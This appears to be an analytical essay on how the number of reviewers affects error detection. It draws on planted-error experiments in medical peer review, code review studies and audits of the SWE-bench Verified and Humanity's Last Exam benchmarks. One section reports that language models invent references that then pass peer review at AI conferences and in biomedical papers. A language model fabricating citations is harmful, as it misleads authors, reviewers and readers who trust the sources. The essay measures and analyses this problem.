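*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the largest experiment, which involved 607 BMJ reviewers. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomized trials. The trials compared ways of organizing clinical work, so reviewers from any medical specialty could judge them. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

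The last column of the table applies the pooled-detection formula to each average.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors counted | Average detection rate | Predicted for three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt | 203 | 10 | 33% | 70% |
| Godlee | 221 | 8 | 25% | 58% |
| Schroter, first paper | 607 | 9 | 29% | 64% |

The BMJ's usual reviewers may do worse than Schroter's volunteers. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), an earlier paper by Schroter's team, reports that about half of the reviewers they considered agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first test paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). The volunteers also knew that the papers were part of a study, which could have made them more careful, or less careful because no real publication depended on their reviews. Some looked up the topic and found the original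 articles. A few of them assumed that the paper was therefore good, while others realized that someone had tampered with it and searched harder.

### Reviewers who stop after three fatal flaws

Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since a reviewer can justify recommending rejection without listing every fault. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who was a reviewer in the BMJ's eight-error experiment, described her review in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had told the journal that the paper contained a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more, but they never asked. She is sure that many other reviewers would have done the same, and she objects to treating peer review as a hunt for errors when much of it is interpretation and judgment.

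Early stopping can't explain all the missed errors, though. It should mainly affect reviewers who had already found enough to reject the paper, yet in Schroter and colleagues' experiment the other reviewers found fewer errors. In each paper, under 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported that the randomization was biased. Biased randomization is a basic fault, because a randomized trial is meant to compare groups that differ only by chance. In Baxt's study, too, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, while the few who would have accepted the paper found 17%.

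The counts of planted errors found probably understate what the more critical reviewers noticed, but they are a better guide to what the lenient ones missed. They also matter to a company that intends to publish its paper regardless. An editor can reject a paper after finding three fatal flaws, but the company needs to know about any others too.

### What three reviewers would find together

The formula's prediction of 64% for three of Schroter's reviewers assumes that all nine errors were equally hard to find, but they clearly weren't. In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomization more often than any other error, and over 60% of those who recommended rejection found it. About two-thirds of reviewers rejected the first paper, so roughly 55% of all reviewers probably found this error, compared with an average of 29% across the nine. At the other extreme, Schroter and colleagues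 warn editors not to rely on reviewers to find errors about a study's context.

Even without a separate rate for every error, these figures limit how much three reviewers could find. Let p₁ to p₉ be the detection rates for the nine errors. If an editor picks three reviewers at random and they work separately, pooled detection is the average of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)³

over the nine errors. The rates have to add up to 2.58, and none can be higher than about 0.55. As before, pooled detection is highest when the rates are as similar as possible and lowest when they are as far apart as possible.

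In the best case, 55% of reviewers find the biased randomization and about 25% find each of the other eight errors. Three reviewers would then find 62% of the errors. In the worst case, 55% of reviewers find each of four errors, 38% find a fifth, and nobody finds the other four. Three reviewers would then find only 49%:

[4 × (1 − 0.45³) + (1 − 0.62³)] / 9 = 0.49

The truth is probably in between. The middle column below uses invented rates of 55, 45, 40, 35, 30, 25, 15, 9 and 4%, which also add up to 2.58 errors per reviewer.

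| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Rates from 55% down to 4% | Four errors nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 63.7% | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 84.9% | 55.4% |

Unequal difficulty thus lowers the share of planted errors that a team of three finds by between 2 and 15 percentage points. Even in the worst case, three reviewers find far more errors than one does. The worst case resembles the ceiling model, though, and a journal that went from three reviewers to ten would gain less than seven points.

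These calculations assume that editors choose reviewers at random, but good editors don't. An editor who sends a paper to a statistician and a clinician hopes each will find errors the other would miss, and three well-chosen reviewers could find more errors than the table suggests.

### Training one reviewer or adding another

After the first paper, some of Schroter's reviewers attended a full-day workshop, others received a self-taught package, and a control group received no training. In the second paper, reviewers with the package found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, those from the workshop found 2.96, and the control group found 2.13. About six months later, the trained groups found slightly more errors in the third paper than the control group did (3.37 and 3.18 against 2.71), but the difference was no longer significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the groups'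 starting scores. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of peer reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

Even where training helped most, adding a second untrained reviewer would probably have helped about as much or somewhat more. Reviewers with the self-taught package found 35% of the errors in the second paper, while untrained reviewers found 24%. The formula gives 42% for two untrained reviewers together, or a little less because some errors are harder to find than others. The advantage of training was that reviewers found about one more error without taking longer, presumably because they knew better what to look for.

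There is better evidence for adding a specialist. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined randomized trials of several ways to improve reviewing. Neither training nor checklists helped, but adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations, enough to make a typical manuscript better than about 72% of those that went through the usual process.

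This result comes from two trials at one Spanish journal, covering 105 manuscripts in total. They come closest in this research to testing the effect of adding a reviewer, but the added reviewer was a statistician, and a second clinician might have added much less. The trials measured how completely and clearly each paper described the research, not whether the research was correct, so they don't show how many errors the statisticians caught.

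### Would a sole reviewer have found more?

The reviewers in the planted-error experiments worked alone and couldn't see anyone else's report, so reassurance from colleagues' silence can't explain why they missed errors. But they knew that journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer, and this could have made them less thorough.

Godlee's experiment gives some reason to doubt that reviewers missed errors because nobody would hold them responsible. She and her colleagues asked some reviewers to sign their reports and others to remain anonymous, and hid the authors' names from some reviewers in each group. If a lack of accountability made reviewers less careful, those who signed should have found more errors. They found slightly fewer, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Reviewers who signed found an average of 1.7 errors when they didn't know who had written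 the paper and 1.8 when they did. Anonymous reviewers found 2.1 and 1.9 respectively, and the 1.9 includes a group who did not know they were in a study.

The laboratory experiments found that people work harder when they expect feedback on their individual results. Signing a review for the authors to see may add less motivation, because the editor already knows who wrote each report. A reviewer who cares about the editor's opinion has a reason to be thorough either way. Bruce and colleagues combined trials in which reviewers expected journals to reveal their names and found a small improvement in report quality (0.14 standard deviations), though this rating covers much more than finding errors.

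The three planted-error experiments show that one reviewer leaves many errors for others to find, and that reviewers who never communicate still tend to miss the same ones. We can't tell from them whether each person would check less in a larger group, because none of the experiments varied how many reviewers a paper had or told some reviewers that they were the only one.

### Fabricated references in accepted papers

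Recognizing biased randomization takes some training, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Language models sometimes invent references, so authors who use them to write or format a bibliography can end up citing papers that don't exist. Many of these references have passed peer review, including at conferences whose reviewers research language models.

The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, about a quarter of those submitted. At least three reviewers had evaluated each one. GPTZero, a Canadian company that detects AI-written text, ran 4,841 of the accepted papers through its citation checker and confirmed 100 invented references in 51 of them. Fortune (2026) put the number of papers at 53 or more. GPTZero had already found 50 invented references in papers under review for another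 AI conference, ICLR 2026.

GPTZero sells the checker, so it profits from alarm about fake references, but it published the list, and anyone who doubts an entry can look it up. Its count may be too low. Researchers who built an open-source checker estimated that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably fabricated. Some of those references may be real, because a search can miss an obscure paper.

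The NeurIPS organizers told Fortune that they had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations that year. They added that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. This is a reasonable defense of the papers, but it doesn't explain why the reviewers missed the wrong references.

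The problem extends beyond AI research. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and another 246 had three or more. They included 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines. Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the affected papers, none of them because of the references. About 0.1% of the biomedical papers were affected, compared with about 1% of the NeurIPS papers in GPTZero's count. The two studies used different methods, so the difference doesn't show that biomedical reviewers are more careful.

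#### Inability or nobody's job

None of these counts gives a detection rate. Reviewers may have caught many other fake references in papers that the conference rejected or the authors corrected, but nobody knows how many. The fake references that got through still offer some clues about why reviewers missed them.

Some of the fake citations would have been hard to spot by reading alone. According to Fortune, some blended real papers into a believable title and list of authors, and a reviewer who knows the field might find such a title familiar. Others took no expertise to spot, such as one The Decoder describes with the placeholder name "John Doe". Reviewers can recognize a placeholder name, so probably none of them read that line, though one may have read it and thought it too trivial to mention.

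All the reviewers were told to flag hallucinations, so it isn't quite true that nobody had the task. But a reviewer can follow that instruction by reporting any fake references they happen to notice, without looking any up. Each may also assume that the authors have checked their own bibliography or that another reviewer will, which would be diffusion of responsibility. A sole reviewer might also skip the references, though, because checking them is dull and seems less important than judging the research. The counts can't separate these explanations, because none of the papers counted had a reviewer who knew that nobody else would check.

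Giving reviewers specific things to check can help them find many more problems. In one trial, early-career researchers used an online tool that took them through nine points about how a clinical trial was reported. They caught 84% of the problems, while the journals' usual reviewers caught 19%. The early-career researchers also wrongly flagged 37% of the points that were fine, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers. The usual reviewers could presumably have noticed a missing description of the randomization, but nobody had asked them to check the nine points one by one.

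If hardly anyone looks up references, each added reviewer only slightly raises the chance of catching a fake one. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of looking up any given reference, three reviewers have about a 6% chance of catching a fake, and ten have about 18%. One person who looks up every reference will catch nearly all the fakes.

Checking references by hand is slow and rarely turns up a fake, which helps explain why reviewers don't volunteer to do it. At a minute per reference, a paper with 50 references would take 50 minutes. By GPTZero's count, about one NeurIPS paper in 95 had a fake reference, so a reviewer would spend around 80 hours for each affected paper found, or 240 hours in total if all three reviewers checked separately. The open-source checker scanned a whole conference for about four cents a paper.

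## What code review data say about the number of reviewers

Some studies of software, unlike the peer review experiments, have varied the number of reviewers. Software projects also record who reviewed each code change and which defects turned up later.

### From inspection meetings to online approval

In code review, programmers read a colleague's code to look for defects before it goes into the product. In 1976, Michael Fagan described a formal version called inspection, in which a small team, ideally of four people, prepared for a meeting and then went through the code together.

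Most programmers now use a lighter process, which Davila and Nunes (2021) describe in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* as flexible and built around online tools. The author posts a small change, often called a pull request, and invites reviewers. They comment when they have time, the author revises the change, and somebody approves it. Some projects require one approval and others require several.

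### One, two or four reviewers

The most direct test of team size took place at Lucent Technologies, where a typical release of one telephone switch's software could require about 1,500 inspections, each by four or more people. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested whether smaller teams would do as well. For 18 months, the researchers followed professional developers writing a new compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Each time a developer finished a unit of about 300 lines, a researcher randomly chose the number of inspectors and drew their names from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

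The reviewers first read the code alone and listed suspected defects. Then they met to decide which were real and to look for more. Some units went to two separate teams. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so Porter and colleagues measured defects found per 1,000 lines instead of detection rates. The median across all 88 inspections was 12, or three to four in a unit of average length.

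| Reviewers | Inspections | Defects found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | Fewer than a team of two or four |
| One team of two | 26 | More than one reviewer |
| One team of four | 13 | No significant difference from one team of two |
| Two teams of one | 23 | No significant difference from one team of two |
| Two teams of two | 19 | No significant difference from one team of two or of four |

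A second reviewer helped, but a third and fourth apparently did not, and they added significantly to the hours spent. Porter and colleagues suggested that companies could cut the usual team from four reviewers to two.

Neither argument against large teams explains this result well. Porter and colleagues found no difference between teams of two and teams of four in how many defects each person found while reading alone, which suggests that people in the larger teams did not make less effort. In the typical team, no defect appeared on more than one person's list, so the reviewers were not all noticing the same obvious defects and missing the rest.

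But four reviewers who each find as many defects as before, without overlap, should together find about twice as many as two. Porter and colleagues suspect that some defects were lost at the meetings, where teams of four dismissed a larger share of the issues their members raised. Some of those issues may have been real defects. However, only 13% of the issues that reviewers listed turned out to be true defects, so a team could dismiss many without losing a real one.

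Chance may be a better explanation. Only 13 inspections had a single team of four, and units of code differ in how many defects they contain. A follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), reported much variation that the structure of the inspections did not explain. The results for two teams of two are similarly puzzling. The two teams found almost none of the same defects, yet together they did no better than one team of two. The experiment is fairly good evidence that one reviewer is too few, but weak evidence that four are no better than two.

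The meetings may also have been useful. Typically, 30% of the defects a team found first came up at the meeting, though in an earlier study of 50 design inspections the figure was about 5%. Panko's spreadsheet groups apparently gained nothing from discussion. We can't tell from these figures whether talking helped or whether people would have found the same defects by spending the extra time reading alone.

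### Simulated teams of up to fifteen

Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections*, objected to judging team size by the number of defects found. An extra reviewer who has any chance of finding a defect the others missed will raise the average number found. By that measure the best team is infinitely large, and an experiment that finds no difference between two reviewers and four was probably too small to detect one. They thought it more useful to ask when another reviewer costs more than the team saves by finding defects early.

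In one study, 16 professional designers inspected the same software design, and the researchers combined their individual results into simulated teams of 2 to 15. Larger teams found more defects, though each added person helped less than the last. The best size depended on how expensive it would be to find a missed defect later and on whether the team held a meeting, which takes up everyone's time. Even assuming modest later costs, the best team was considerably larger than two.

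Their argument holds only if people read as carefully in a larger team as in a smaller one. Nobody in a simulated team of 15 knew about the other 14, so the simulation can't test whether they do.

Even if they do, the gains can be much smaller than the pooled-detection formula predicts. Boodoo and colleagues cite an experiment with 27 graduate students in nine teams of three. The average team found 35% of the defects, and the nine teams combined found 78%. If the teams' misses had been independent, the combined figure would have been

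1 − (1 − 0.35)^9 = 98%

Three to four independent teams would have been enough to reach 78%. The shortfall is consistent with some defects being hard for all the students.

One remedy is to have people read in different ways. *Influence of team size and defect detection technique on inspection effectiveness* (Biffl and Gutjahr, 2001) used data from a controlled experiment to model teams whose members didn't communicate. It compared reading techniques, which are set procedures for going through a document. When everyone used the same technique, the benefit of adding another person shrank quickly. Above a certain team size, a mix of techniques found more defects and made better use of the team's time. Eventually, an extra inspector still found more defects, but not enough to justify the added time.

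A company with a fixed number of hours has to choose between a few people reading for longer and many reading briefly. Mäntylä's *How many individuals to use in a QA task* shows that the best number of people depends on the budget and on how the chance of finding each defect changes with time. Ten people with an hour each might be ideal for finding typos, but if it takes three hours to understand the code well enough to see a defect, all ten will miss it. Boodoo and colleagues describe an industrial study in which teams of four found twice the share of defects that teams of three did, but three people who prepared slowly seemed to do as well as four who prepared quickly.

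### Invitations that reviewers ignore

Online reviewers can easily ignore an invitation, whereas an absence from one of Fagan's inspections would have been hard to miss. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2018) examined 230,090 changes to four large projects (Android, LibreOffice, OpenStack and Qt). Depending on the project, between 16% and 66% of changes had at least one invited reviewer who never responded. The number who didn't respond rose with the number invited.

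Inviting more reviewers makes it more likely that at least one will fail to respond, even if the number invited doesn't affect anyone's behavior. If each person independently ignores 20% of invitations, the chance that at least one fails to respond is 20% with one person invited, 49% with three and 67% with five. To show diffusion of responsibility, researchers would have to find that each person becomes less likely to respond as more people are invited.

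Ruangwan and colleagues found that people's habits better predicted whether they would respond. Someone who had usually taken part in past reviews was more likely to respond, and experience of writing code for the project also mattered. In interviews from an earlier study, developers mainly said they hadn't responded because they lacked time, had other priorities or weren't interested in the change. As with the participants in the seizure experiment, they may not have known or admitted that others influenced them. Whatever their reasons, a list of invited reviewers overstates how many people will review a change.

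### Risky code attracts more reviewers

Ruangwan and colleagues cite several studies that link low participation in reviews to more defects later. They also cite a 2015 study by Kononenko and colleagues that found a significant relationship between the number of invited reviewers and whether reviewed changes turned out to have bugs.

Links between the number of reviewers and the number of defects are hard to interpret because authors often invite more people to review changes that look risky. Suppose 5% of routine changes contain a defect and get one reviewer, while 30% of risky changes contain a defect and get three. If reviewers are independent and each finds half the defects, 2.5% of routine changes and 3.75% of risky changes would still contain a defect after review.

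| Type of change | Reviewers | Defective before review | Defective after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Risky | 3 | 30% | 3.8% |

The extra reviewers reduced defects, since one reviewer would have left defects in 15% of the risky changes, but the last column alone makes it look as if they made the code worse. The bias can also make extra reviewers look more useful than they are, because a well-organized team may both invite more reviewers and write better code.

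Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated an influential study that had linked poor review participation to later defects. They reused its data on Qt and added data on Google's Chrome browser. The results for review measures changed from one release to the next and depended heavily on which other factors the model included. In one Qt release, the model explained 62% of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61% without them. In the next release, it explained 66% and 64%. A component's size, the number of people who had written it and its past defects predicted later defects much better than the review measures did.

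They then mapped how the measures were related and found no direct link between any review measure and later defects. Parts of the software with more reviewers also tended to have had more defects in the past, as one would expect if defect-prone code attracts reviewers. But they counted everyone who had reviewed any change to a whole directory. A directory could have twenty reviewers even if each change had only one, so the study provides little evidence about whether a particular change needs a second reviewer.

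#### Security defects in Chromium OS

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied code reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebooks. They compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. They included the number of reviewers because of Linus's Law, the idea that bugs are easy to find when enough people look at the code.

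The number of reviewers made no significant difference. Each additional one multiplied the odds of catching a defect by 1.04, which could easily be chance (p = 0.67). Independent reviewers should have had a much larger effect. If each finds a share p of defects, going from one reviewer to two multiplies the odds by

(2 − p) / (1 − p)

This factor is always at least 2. At p = 0.3, for example, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.04, a factor of 2.4.

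The choice of factors may explain part of the gap. Paul and colleagues adjusted for how long the review took and the number of comments, but an extra reviewer may help by adding time and comments. They also adjusted for a change's complexity and the number of directories it affected, but they couldn't account for every reason a change might look risky. The result is still hard to square with the idea that each extra reviewer catches a steady share of the remaining errors.

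The type of defect mattered far more. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, but only 9 of the 81 failures to check input properly and none of the 13 failures to verify that data was authentic. Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognize from a few lines and to miss those that require running the code or understanding a larger part of it. If so, a second person who reads the same few lines will probably miss the same defects.

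Paul and colleagues found the caught defects by searching review comments for security terms and took the missed ones from a bug database, so these counts are not detection rates. The search terms included the names of some dangerous functions, which may have made catches involving those functions easier to find.

More surprisingly, people who had done many reviews were less likely to catch a security defect, although people who had often reviewed the same file did better. Paul and colleagues suggest that the experienced reviewers may have been tired or rushed, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach the skills needed to find security problems. Developers might also send their hardest changes to experienced reviewers, in which case the lower catch rate would be weak evidence about those reviewers' ability.

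### Assigning one person at Meta

A randomized test at Meta provides the clearest evidence that shared responsibility affects code review. Programmers there can ask a whole team to review a change instead of choosing a person. They may not mind who reviews it, or may not know who would be best when the code belongs to another team. The engineers who ran the review system suspected that the bystander effect was slowing these reviews.

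*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in assigning one person to review a change in addition to a team. The researchers divided 12,500 code authors evenly into two groups. In the control group, a change sent to a team went only to the team. In the other group, software also assigned one person at random from the three it ranked as best placed to review the change. The ranking relied mainly on how much time each person had recently spent looking at the author's work and how many reviews they had been assigned.

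Naming a person as reviewer cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%, counting both waiting and active reviewing. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly (p = 0.37), so changes probably waited less before somebody opened them. One developer worried that the assigned reviews would take time away from other reviews, but Rigby and colleagues found no significant delay for changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta then adopted the system for all changes that authors sent only to a team.

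The test measured speed but didn't count the defects that reviewers found. Reviewers can spend the same time on a change but pay less attention to it, as the experiment with the robot inspector suggested. Rigby and colleagues also didn't compare teams of different sizes. Their result shows that a team can be slow to start a job that isn't assigned to anyone in particular, which is a different problem from reading carelessly after starting.

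Naming a person may not be the whole explanation either, because the software also picked somebody likely to know the author's work. A test that assigned a random team member would separate the two effects. Authors do seem to care about having a suitable reviewer. In another of Meta's experiments, the software moved reviewers who were less busy up the list of suggestions. Authors then chose the top suggestion for 20% of changes instead of 30%, and often chose someone more experienced further down the list.

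### Reviewing code written by AI

AI tools let programmers produce more code without adding people to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

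| Share of changes with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of human-reviewed changes with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the other changes without it. They may also have commented less because an AI reviewer had already raised the same points.

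Developers at the company later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes within two weeks. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, including some that take longer to surface. The results rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a gradual decline.

When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those written by AI received about 9% more human comments than the others. Reviewers were therefore not simply approving AI code without checking it. The shortage of attention affected the company's code as a whole.

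*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar decline in open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. On changes without detectable AI use, they wrote 46% as many, though some of those changes may also have involved AI. Longer changes could also explain part of the decline. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the same number of comments per change would mean about 43% fewer per line.

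Studies disagree about how often code changes written by AI agents are reviewed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 61% of 33,596 such changes had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, and 16% showed some human participation. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for changes written by people. The first study pooled all the changes, while the second calculated a rate for each project before combining them, so that a few huge projects would not dominate. Review may therefore have become normal in most projects while a few large ones still accept much unreviewed code.

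Even when people review agents' code, they may not study it closely. In every month that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* covers, projects accepted agents' changes faster than those written by people, though easier tasks could account for some of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review, and suggested that many dealt with simple problems.

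These studies suggest that human attention per change has fallen at the company and in AI research projects. They record whether anyone reviewed a change and how much reviewers wrote, but not how many people reviewed it, so they can't show whether the usual number of reviewers has changed.

AI-written code may also make a second reviewer less useful. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that people make many kinds of mistakes, which a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot. A language model, however, produces code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. A programmer who writes a change unaided also has to understand the code first, whereas someone reviewing an AI's change can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis bases his argument on psychology and doesn't test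 it on reviewers. If he is right, two reviewers who approve code because it looks correct will tend to miss the same faults.

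## Faulty benchmark questions that several reviewers approved

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Reviewing one item is a small, well-defined job, and several people often assess the same item separately. For two well-known benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam, the organizers published their reviewer instructions, and later audits found many faults that the reviewers had let through.

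### Three developers for every coding task

The misdrawn GPT-5 chart showed scores on a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives a model the code of an open-source project and a user's description of a problem with it. The model changes the code, and a program then runs tests the model never sees. These tests come from the change that originally fixed the problem, so they can require things the description doesn't mention. In one task from the original SWE-bench, a user complained that a setting had no effect. The hidden test required the exact wording of a warning message, which the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read.

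OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove such tasks. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers labeling each task. They rated from 0 to 3 how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three annotators gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

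Under this rule, a fault survives only if all three annotators miss it, as in the pooled-detection formula. The rule also adds up everyone's false alarms, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had probably removed many good tasks. The annotators often disagreed. The table combines OpenAI's percentages with the number of unanimous labels in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which reused the data.

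| Annotators who objected | To the description | To the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 38.9% |
| One or two | 34.7% | 42.3% |
| All three | 3.6% | 18.8% |

### An audit of the tasks that a model failed

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific details, such as the name of a new function, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the task description. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

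The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it covered (59.4%), so at least 16.4% of the full 500 are faulty. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark because the audit covered tasks that a model had failed. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so those tasks will include an unusually large share of faulty ones. Epoch AI, a research group, had put the error rate between 5% and 10%, partly because three annotators had assessed every task.

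Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two AI models to assess all 500 tasks. They flagged the 117 tasks (23%) for which both models judged that the tests could reject a reasonable, correct fix. On tasks that earlier evidence had marked as faulty or sound, the method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

The share of tasks flagged also depends heavily on which tasks are sampled. Aggarwal and Hu looked at the 30 best sets of solutions that developers had submitted. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 solved, but only 5% of those that at least 27 solved. When Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the flagged tests, 61% of the solutions that had failed them now passed. Some of these may still be wrong, because 29% of failed solutions also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

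A review can miss many faults and still catch most of them. Of 1,699 tasks, at least one annotator objected to the tests in 1,038, and all three accepted the tests in the other 661. If 15% to 23% of those 661 were faulty, the annotators missed about 100 to 150 faulty tasks. Even if only half of the 1,038 were faulty, the annotators together would have caught 77% to 84% of all the faulty tasks.

### Why all three annotators accepted the same tests

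The votes in the table make it possible to estimate how many faults should have survived if the annotators' misses had been independent. Let f be the share of tasks with faulty tests, and p the chance that an annotator notices that a given task is faulty. Assume for now that there were no false alarms. All three annotators object to a share fp³ of the tasks, and at least one objects to a share f(1 − (1 − p)³). Matching these to the table gives

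fp³ = 0.188

f(1 − (1 − p)³) = 0.611

The solution is that each annotator catches 67% of faulty tasks (p) and 63% of all tasks are faulty (f). About 3.7% of the faulty tasks would then get past all three annotators, and about 6% of the tasks that all three accepted would be faulty. Allowing for false alarms would lower the 6%, because some objections would then be to sound tasks rather than to faults that the other annotators missed.

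The 2026 audit found that at least 75 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 15%, had tests that were too strict or checked for unmentioned features. If the annotators had missed faults independently, fewer than half as many faulty tasks would have remained. Either some faults must have been hard for all the annotators to recognize, or the annotators must have shared a more lenient standard than the auditors did.

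*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* contains more direct evidence. Two of its authors went through the tasks on which all three annotators had agreed and removed 148 from the data on tests, either because the annotators had accepted a test that required an exact error message missing from the description, or because the two authors couldn't agree on the task. The 148 amount to more than a fifth of the tasks whose tests all three annotators had accepted. The problem of missing error messages was already known, since OpenAI had used an example of it to explain why the screening was needed. The annotators may have noticed that the tests required exact wording and rated this as minor, but in that case three people made the same lenient judgment.

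Another possible explanation is that the annotators relied on one another. OpenAI says that they reviewed the tasks independently, but not whether they knew that two others would see each task, which may have led them to put in less effort. But any general drop in effort is already reflected in the 67%, so it can't explain why more faults survived than that rate predicts. SWE-bench Verified is therefore consistent with the view that reviewers miss the same errors, at least for tests that are too strict.

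These faults are hard to see because an annotator has to imagine a correct solution that differs from the original one. By 2026, OpenAI could look at solutions that models had written. In one task it describes, models often fixed the problem in the description and then failed tests for two other problems. Failed solutions were a weaker sign of a faulty task in 2024, when GPT-4o solved only 33.2% of the benchmark and most failures probably came from the model's errors. The auditors had more people per task than the annotators, but they also knew where to look.

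Tests can also be too weak and accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failed tasks is poorly suited to finding. Aggarwal and Hu cite researchers whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. The 2024 annotators didn't have to rate this problem, though they could mention it in a free-text box for other major issues. If they missed it, the instructions are probably a bigger reason than a shared blind spot.

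### Five minutes per question

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, collected them from nearly 1,000 contributors. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes and made anyone with an accepted question a co-author.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe the selection. Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and a question could go forward only if the models failed it. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Like the audit of SWE-bench Verified, this filter concentrates faults. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked as failing. Suppose that 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and that all of these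 got through. They would make up about 16% of the questions that reached human reviewers:

0.03 / (13,000 / 70,000) = 0.16

The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose questions in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, which the organizers expected to take three to five minutes each. Phan and colleagues asked reviewers to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, unless they lacked the knowledge or solving the question would take more than five minutes. Reviewers could mark a question "unsure" if the answer didn't convince them. By comparison, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* cites an average of about an hour for annotating a coding task.

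One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail. A biologist who doesn't know the answer probably can't establish it in five minutes. Under these rules, three such biologists could all approve the question without any of them checking the answer.

The second round was an open review. The organizers picked reviewers who had done thorough work in the first round, and these reviewers graded each question after seeing the earlier feedback. The organizers then made the final decision. Some of the reviewers may have taken a good first-round score as a sign that somebody had verified the answer. But even if none did, the second rubric was mainly about difficulty, interest and whether models had failed the question, and it contained no instruction to solve the question.

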